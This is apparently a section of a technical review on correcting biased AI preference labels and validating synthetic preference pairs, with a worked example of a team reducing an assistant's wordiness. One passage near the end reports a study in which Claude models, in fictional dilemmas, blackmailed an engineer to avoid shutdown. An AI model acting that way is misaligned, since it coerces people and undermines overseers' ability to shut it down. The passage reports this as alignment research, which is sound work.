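On Pick-a-Pic, where Qwen's labels matched human labels on about 83% of pairs, the correction raised the score by about 0.2 over uncorrected mixing. On HPDv2, where they matched on about 93%, it raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.03. A smaller gain is expected there, since a better labeller leaves less bias to correct. HPDv2 may also have been a weak test, because SD1.5 scored no higher with 5,000 human labels than with 1,250.

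PickScore also helped choose the training pairs. When Pham and colleagues repeated the SD1.5 test on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs from Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO's advantage over uncorrected mixing fell from 0.20 to 0.06. A different reward model still ranked DeDPO's image first among the methods on 28.7% of prompts, compared with 23.1% for uncorrected mixing.

Human raters also preferred DeDPO to uncorrected mixing, by 57.3% to 42.7% on visual quality and 54.1% to 45.9% overall, excluding ties. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO in 54.0% of overall judgements, so DeDPO probably didn't quite match it. The raters never compared DeDPO with the model trained on 1,250 human labels alone, so the evidence that adding corrected AI labels helps comes only from automatic scores.

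### How much the AI labels add

The correction removes bias, but a small human sample makes it noisy. In the worked example, the corrected share of 60% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the 1,250 human labels alone. Reaching 1.2 with only human labels would take about 1,670 of them, so the 3,750 AI labels add as much precision as about 420 more human labels.

They may still be worth buying. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, 3,750 AI labels cost about $38 and 420 human labels about $550. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At $0.10 each, the 420 human labels would cost $42.

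Adding more AI labels soon stops helping. *ABC-Align* proves that, unless the AI labels predict the human ones perfectly, the number of human labels limits how far any unbiased correction of this type can reduce the variance. In the example, even unlimited AI labels with the best possible weighting would give only the precision of 2,250 human labels. Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added AI-labelled pairs to a fixed set of 1,250 human labels. DeDPO's score rose slightly as the number of added pairs grew to about 39,000 but was lower at 99,000, although the added pairs were also of lower quality.

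Even with the correction, poor AI labels can make the results worse than using human labels alone. If the AI labelled every pair at random, DeDPO's estimate in a case like the example would be only as precise as one from about 710 human labels, which is less precise than ignoring the AI. When Pham and colleagues randomised the AI labels until they were right half the time, DeDPO scored 21.65 on Pick-a-Pic with SD1.5, below the 21.76 from human labels alone. Puzzlingly, DeDPO did almost as well with labels from CLIP as with labels from Qwen, even though CLIP, an older model, also agreed with people only half the time. Some versions of the method avoid the problem by tuning the weight on the AI labels, if necessary down to zero.

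*ABC-Align* goes further and deliberately leaves some bias in place when the correction is too noisy. The best fraction of the bias to remove is

$$\frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here B is the size of the bias and S is the variance in the human labels that the AI labels can't predict. For the share in the worked example, B is 0.2 and S is 0.133, so the formula removes 99.7% of the bias with 1,250 human labels but only 75% with ten. *ABC-Align* applies the formula to the gradient at each training step, where n is the number of human labels in one batch, so noise matters more than it would if n were the size of the whole human sample.

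### Which pairs people label, and what they prefer

The proof assumes that the pairs people label are chosen at random. Suppose people in the worked example label only pairs with unusual styles, where the AI's share for the photorealistic image is 40 points too low. Adding 40 points to the AI's overall share of 40% would give 80%, but the true share is 60%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most related methods for evaluating AI assume a random or otherwise fixed sampling scheme.

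A human sample can still be usable if some kinds of pair were more likely to be chosen than others. If one kind is twice as likely to reach a human labeller, each correction from it should count half as much. But this weighting can't correct for pairs that had no chance of being chosen.

DeDPO is also unbiased only relative to the people in the sample, so if they prefer flattery, the correction would restore that preference. A milder example comes from Pick-a-Pic, whose users tended to favour photorealistic images even when these missed some of the style the prompt asked for, while Qwen gave more weight to style. The correction moves the generator towards the users' choices, although the images Qwen preferred may sometimes have followed the prompt more closely.

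### The same correction for text

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same formula to language models. The human-labelled pairs can come from an existing dataset with a different writing style. To compensate, the method weights each of these pairs by the product of the probability ratios for its two answers, the kind of ratio that Lin and colleagues used for experimental data.

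In their main experiments, 20% of the pairs had trusted labels and a deliberately biased AI judge labelled the rest. For summaries, for example, the judge favoured longer ones and agreed with the trusted labels 63% of the time. The results are win rates against a fixed set of alternatives for each task:

| Task | Uncorrected mixing | Corrected | Trusted labels on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing film reviews positively | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
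| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29 to 55% of the gap between uncorrected mixing and fully trusted labels, compared with the 96 to 100% that Pham and colleagues report for PickScore. When only 5% of the summary pairs (about 740) had trusted labels, the correction raised the win rate by 2.4 points with the model that supplied those labels as judge, but by only 0.4 points with another judge.

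Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels for summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model supplied them for film reviews, so no people labelled these pairs for the study. Xia and colleagues also didn't train a model on the trusted 20% alone, so their results can't show whether the biased labels added anything. The correction seems to carry over to text, but a test with human labels and that baseline would be much more convincing.

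### Sending selected pairs to people

A developer can try to find the AI's individual mistakes and have people fix them, instead of measuring its average error. In the worked example, the AI mislabels 1,000 of the 5,000 pairs. If people relabel 1,250 random pairs, they fix about 250 mistakes. If a selection method picked 1,250 pairs that included 600 of the mistakes, relabeling them would raise the share of labels favoring the photorealistic image from 40% to 52%. That is still below the correct 60%, but the repaired labels are right individually, not just on average.

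*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on AI labels, then looks for pairs where the model's scores contradict the AI label or only narrowly support it. These pairs are the most likely to be mislabelled. The method automatically flips the labels of the most extreme cases, sends the next group to people for labelling, and trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels most likely to be correct. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO. The table shows win rates against the model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

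| Labels for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% selected human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selection clearly made better use of the human labels than random mixing did. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement over all-human labels to reduced noise. That is plausible, but relabelling everything with a reward model may also remove minority preferences, and an AI judge might not penalise that loss.

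Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* (2025) also routes each pair to either a person or an AI. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on it with a method that looks for confident mistakes. If the AI labeller gives one answer in a pair a 90% chance of winning and three other models give it 30% on average, the labeller's expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57. If all four models give it 50%, the expected squared error is 0.25. The method would therefore usually send the first pair to a person, whereas a rule based only on uncertainty would choose the second.

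With true labels on 20% of pairs, DPO achieved 75 to 86% of the average improvement in predicting preferences that it achieved with true labels on every pair. When the pairs to label were selected by uncertainty, it achieved 40 to 49%. The test used synthetic personas instead of real people, whose preferences may be harder to predict. The method also can't find a mistake that all the models share, such as a preference for flattery.

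A random sample would catch that mistake, because it doesn't depend on which labels a model flags as doubtful. The two approaches can also work together. When Ding and colleagues also used the selected labels to correct the remaining AI labels, average results barely changed, but predictions improved for the personas whose preferences the model had predicted worst.

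## How to validate a set of generated pairs: a worked example

Checks on generated pairs range from a few minutes of computing to a live experiment on users. It makes sense to run the quickest ones first, and to decide beforehand which results would stop the project. The example below follows a team whose writing assistant is too wordy. The team and its figures are invented, but the cited studies are real.

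The assistant writes emails, summaries, explanations and step-by-step instructions, and the team has 2,500 prompts of each kind. For every prompt, the team marked the assistant's ordinary answer as chosen. It then asked a second model to pad that answer, using a list of flaws such as repeating the question or adding a closing summary, and marked the padded version as rejected. This produced 10,000 constructed pairs, but nobody had compared the two answers in any of them.

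### Guessing the label from simple clues

The easiest check is to measure how well simple rules predict the label. Picking the shorter answer matches the label on 99% of the team's pairs. That alone is no reason to stop, because pairs meant to teach brevity must differ in length. But a model can learn almost nothing else from these pairs.

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, test for these two things separately. They measure usable information, the amount by which some input reduces a model's uncertainty about the label. A feature is "applicable" if it provides such information by itself, and "sufficient" if the full text adds practically nothing more. When half of the labels go each way, there is one bit of uncertainty to remove. A feature that predicts the label with accuracy a removes

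$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits, or 0.92 when a is 99%. Everything else in the team's pairs can add at most 0.08 bits. In the Reddit dataset SHP, by comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that length provided 0.066 bits and the rest of the text another 0.069, so length was applicable but far from sufficient.

The team wants the assistant to drop padding but keep whatever the user asked for, and length can't distinguish the two. The team therefore replaces 3,000 padded pairs with 1,500 pairs of answers, each pair used twice with different prompts. One answer might give the time of a meeting, while the other also lists who is coming. The short answer is chosen if the prompt asks only for the time, and the long one if it also asks who is coming. Any rule that ignores the prompt is right on exactly half of these pairs. Over the whole dataset, the shorter answer is now the chosen one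 84% of the time.

Next, the team trains a small classifier on the answers without their prompts, using only the first 50 words of each so that total length is hidden. Openings can contain much of the preference signal, as *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that cutting answers to 40 or 50% of their length made little difference to the reward models trained on them.

The team's classifier is right on 97% of the padded pairs. It relies partly on real padding, such as "It is worth noting that", but also on curly quotation marks, which only the second model uses. DPO could learn this difference in punctuation instead of brevity, much as Wang and colleagues suspect that models learned to recognise GPT-4o's style from easily separable safety pairs. To remove the difference, the team has the second model rewrite the chosen answers too, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did for both sides of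 its pairs.

*DynaCF* (2026) describes a useful follow-up test for a reward model trained on the pairs. The test neutralises a surface property of the chosen answer, such as formatting or tone, leaves the rejected answer unchanged, and counts how often the model's preference flips. If changing the quotation marks flips many preferences, the model has learned to rely on punctuation it should ignore.

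The team would stop if a classifier could still predict most labels on the padded pairs from clues unrelated to padding. Passing this check means only that the team found no such clue, and it isn't evidence that anyone prefers the chosen answers.

The team should also look at its older preference data, which may have made the assistant wordy. Zhang and colleagues removed the SHP pairs in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000. After DPO on the remaining pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 56.6 words instead of 108.8, and its accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.11%. A filter like this might fix the wordiness without any new pairs.

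### Asking 400 users

The team now draws 100 random pairs from each kind of task and shows each pair to a different user. The two answers appear in random order without labels, and users can say "no difference". At $1 each, the rate in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the 400 comparisons cost $400.

| Task | Prefer the chosen answer | No difference | Prefer the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 82 | 12 | 6 |
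| Summaries | 79 | 11 | 10 |
| Explanations | 73 | 13 | 14 |
| Instructions | 46 | 14 | 40 |
| All | 280 | 50 | 70 |

Users agree with the label on 70% of pairs. The 95% interval is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{400}} = 0.70 \pm 0.045$$

or roughly 65.5 to 74.5%. This assumes independent judgements. If 40 users had judged ten pairs each, with a correlation of 0.1 between one user's answers, the 400 judgements would be worth about 210 independent ones and the margin would grow to 6.2 points.

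The team decided beforehand to stop if the lower end of the interval fell below 60%, and to drop any task where users didn't clearly prefer the chosen answers. The dataset passes overall, but the instruction pairs fail. Of the 86 users who had a preference on those pairs, 53% favoured the chosen answer, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Someone assembling a shelf may want the reminders that count as padding on the flaw list. The team removes the instruction pairs, which it would have kept if it had looked only at the average.

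Without a "no difference" option, the users who chose it for 50 pairs would probably have split about evenly, raising the apparent agreement to 76%. The team would not have known that one pair in eight would train the model on a preference its user didn't have.

An agreement rate of 70% is realistic for this kind of pair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used GPT-4o to lengthen answers, instructing it to change nothing else. The majority of human judges preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while reward models preferred it in 60.1%. Labelling the shorter answer as chosen would therefore have matched the human majority about two-thirds of the time. But the study's agreement figure implies that all three judges made the same choice on only about 16% of the length pairs, so a single vote is weak evidence about any one pair.

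Because the 400 pairs are a random sample within each task, the team could also use them to correct the other labels, as DeDPO does. But the correction would carry over any faults in the users' answers.

Some of those answers may not reflect a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from how the question is put. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from the paper's data changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Wordiness is probably easier to judge than harm, but a single round of voting doesn't show which votes are firm preferences and which are guesses. Users who skim two drafts may also miss that the shorter one leaves out something they will need later.

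### Why the authors of the flaw list need outside judges

Judging the pairs itself would have saved the team the $400, but its votes would mostly have matched the list of flaws it had asked for, because its members would have recognised them. They are well placed to check whether a rejected answer contains the intended padding, but that check doesn't show whether users mind it.

A written list is also likely to miss part of what readers value. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, including editors' decisions, prizes and readers' votes. They compared models that predicted these judgements from automatic checks and written criteria with models that also learned from the texts. The checks and criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, maths,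 journalism and law, but only 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Giving the written criteria more weight in a preference model made the model capture less of the preference that those criteria didn't cover.

Spangher and colleagues took care to remove misleading cues from the data but don't claim to have shown what the remaining gap consists of. Their texts are also quite different from office emails. Still, their annotators found that the gaps tended to arise when work was novel, surprising or clearly written, and clear writing is close to what this team wants. A rule against closing summaries can't list every case where a summary helps the reader.

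### Comparing planted padding with real padding

Users have complained that 200 of the assistant's real answers were too long. Two people who didn't write the flaw list sort these and 200 of the padded answers by their main kind of padding.

| Main kind of padding | Real answers | Padded answers in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Background nobody asked for | 46% | 8% |
| Closing summary | 27% | 24% |
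| Repeated or obvious caveats | 17% | 20% |
| Inflated wording | 10% | 48% |

The most common real fault is rare in the team's pairs, which is the condition it had set for stopping. Training on these pairs would mostly discourage inflated wording, which the assistant seldom uses, and would do little to reduce the background that users complain about. The team therefore makes new pairs, with real wordy answers as the rejected responses and shortened versions of them as the chosen ones. It then repeats the two earlier checks on the new pairs.

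This mismatch is easy to create by accident. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* acknowledges that its synthetic changes may not cover the ways the same faults occur naturally. Its example of a lengthened answer turns a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise into one that recommends "at least 30 minutes daily" and mentions "muscular fortification". The new version adds information and jargon as well as length.

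Complaints are an incomplete record of failures, though, because users who find an answer too long may delete half of it without complaining. The comparison also can't reveal faults that the assistant doesn't have yet, such as curtness that this training might cause.

### Training on true, reversed and shuffled labels

The team now trains nine copies of the assistant, three on the true labels, three on reversed labels and three on labels set by coin flips. The assistant's answers averaged 220 words before training. After training, they average 158 words with the true labels, 305 with the reversed labels and 216 with the coin-flip labels.

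When coin flips set the labels, each answer is equally likely to win and the DPO loss is smallest at a margin of zero, so ideal training would change nothing. Any large change in those runs must come from something other than the labels. The team would stop if shuffled or reversed labels shortened the answers nearly as much as the true labels did. This could happen, since in the maths experiment by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, training a model to prefer wrong answers over right ones still raised its score.

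Reversing the labels lowered the number of headings in Geng and colleagues' bold-heading experiment, but differences on ordinary benchmarks can be much smaller. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers over a weaker model's, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. Differences this small are hard to separate from chance without several runs.

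*ResponseRank* (2025) uses a similar control to test measures of how strongly people prefer one answer over another. It compares reward models trained with these measures against one trained with random strength rankings. Using agreement among annotators raised a benchmark score by 3.0 points over training without any strength information. Response time worked poorly, although it also sounds like a plausible measure.

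These controls show that the labels caused a change, but not which feature of the answers the model learned. The three averages could be the same if the assistant had learned only to be brief, regardless of what the user needed. Some answers could also have become far too short even if the average looks reasonable. The team also reads the shortest tenth of the new answers, because DPO can push a feature well past anything in the training pairs, as it did with the number of headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

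### Testing on other pairs and other behaviour

The trained assistant correctly ranks 96% of the constructed pairs held out of training, but the same process made those pairs and the training data. A harder test uses natural pairs, in which users compared two ordinary answers from the original assistant. If the trained model ranked 54% of 400 such pairs correctly, the 95% interval would run from 49 to 59%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The team would stop, because the model might have learned nothing about the choices users face.

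*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows how a model can change in the intended direction without clearly agreeing more with people. After retraining on 1,000 extra pairs whose rejected answers had been artificially lengthened, reward models preferred the longer answer 15.2 percentage points less often. Their disagreement with human judges fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0.

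The team also has to test behaviour that its pairs never covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows why in a much more serious case. The researchers were trying to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on three tests of this kind. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar scenarios, all showing good behaviour, lowered the rate to 15%. Training on answers with better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and training on more of these answers lowered it to about 1%.

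However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it removes the failures a developer can see and may leave others in place. A different dataset, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, matched the improvement on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall audit result.

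These experiments didn't use DPO, and the size of the effects may not carry over to wordiness. But the team's 96% has the same weakness as the low rates on the matching tests. The team therefore checks whether the new assistant still writes 500 words when asked to, keeps safety warnings, answers every part of a question and replies tactfully to bad news. General benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments, datasets that led to nearly the same average benchmark scores led to very different levels of safety.

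A test of this kind also needs enough prompts, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the number from the smallest difference that matters. Suppose the old assistant misses part of the request in 5% of its answers, and the team would stop if the new one did so in 7%. The team needs about 2,200 answers from each assistant, or somewhat fewer if both answer the same prompts, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Even with enough answers, the team can find only the side effects it thought to test for.

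### Comparing the old and new assistants

Finally, the team asks whether users prefer the new assistant. It shows them answers from both versions side by side and decides that a 55% win rate is the smallest improvement worth having. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for the number of judgements:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4\delta^2} = \frac{7.84}{4 \times 0.05^2} \approx 780$$

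δ is the distance from an even split, and 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 90% power, the team needs 1,051 judgements. The formula leaves out ties, so if one user in eight sees no difference, the team needs about 900 comparisons for 80% power.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate δ. In one of Lee's examples, a 56% win rate from 50 judgements implies that the full test needs 731 judgements for 90% power. But the 95% interval for such a pilot runs from about 42 to 70%, so its estimate of δ is very rough. The smallest improvement that matters is a safer basis for the sample-size calculation. Lee also stresses that a non-significant result often means the test was too small, not that the models are equally good.

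Small tests can also mislead in the other direction. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a report that rounding the corners of a button raised clicks by 55%. The original test had 919 visits and a p-value of 0.037. Much larger tests found little or no effect. In a small test, only an exaggerated estimate can reach statistical significance, a problem known as the winner's curse.

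The team would also like to know whether people use the shorter drafts. The assistant offers suggestions beside a document, and users click on 2.7% of them. A relative rise of 6.7%, the improvement that Jiang and colleagues reported for AdLlama, would bring this to 2.88%. The absolute difference is only 0.181 percentage points, and a common rule of thumb gives the number of impressions needed in each group:

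$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.027 \times 0.973}{0.00181^2} \approx 128{,}000$$

Here p is the original click rate and δ is the absolute difference. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, which again corresponds to 80% power. The factor of two accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' click rates. Allowing for the slightly greater variance at the higher rate gives about 130,000.

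These impressions must be independent, but impressions from the same user rarely are. If each user sees 20 suggestions and the correlation between impressions from the same user is 0.05, the team would need 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many impressions. That is about 250,000 impressions from 12,500 users in each group. The team should also randomise users rather than individual suggestions.

Jiang and colleagues also randomised by advertiser, with 34,849 in the trial. Based on their standard error, a trial of that size would detect a true 6.7% rise only about 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 58,000 advertisers.

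Even a well-powered test produces some false wins. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists success rates for companies' experiments, with a median of about 10%. If 100 out of 1,000 changes really help, a test with 80% power will find about 80 of them. About 22 of the other 900 will also look like significant improvements by chance, so more than a fifth of the apparent wins are false. The new assistant should have better odds after passing the earlier checks, but if it wins narrowly, the test would still be worth repeating.

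The team decides in advance not to release the new assistant if the side-by-side test shows no significant preference for it or the click rate clearly falls. Neither test can show which pairs helped or whether a draft worked after the user sent it. A shorter email may win the comparison and get the click, but then prompt a reply asking for the detail it left out. To find out, the team would have to track some of the drafts for longer and count the follow-up questions.
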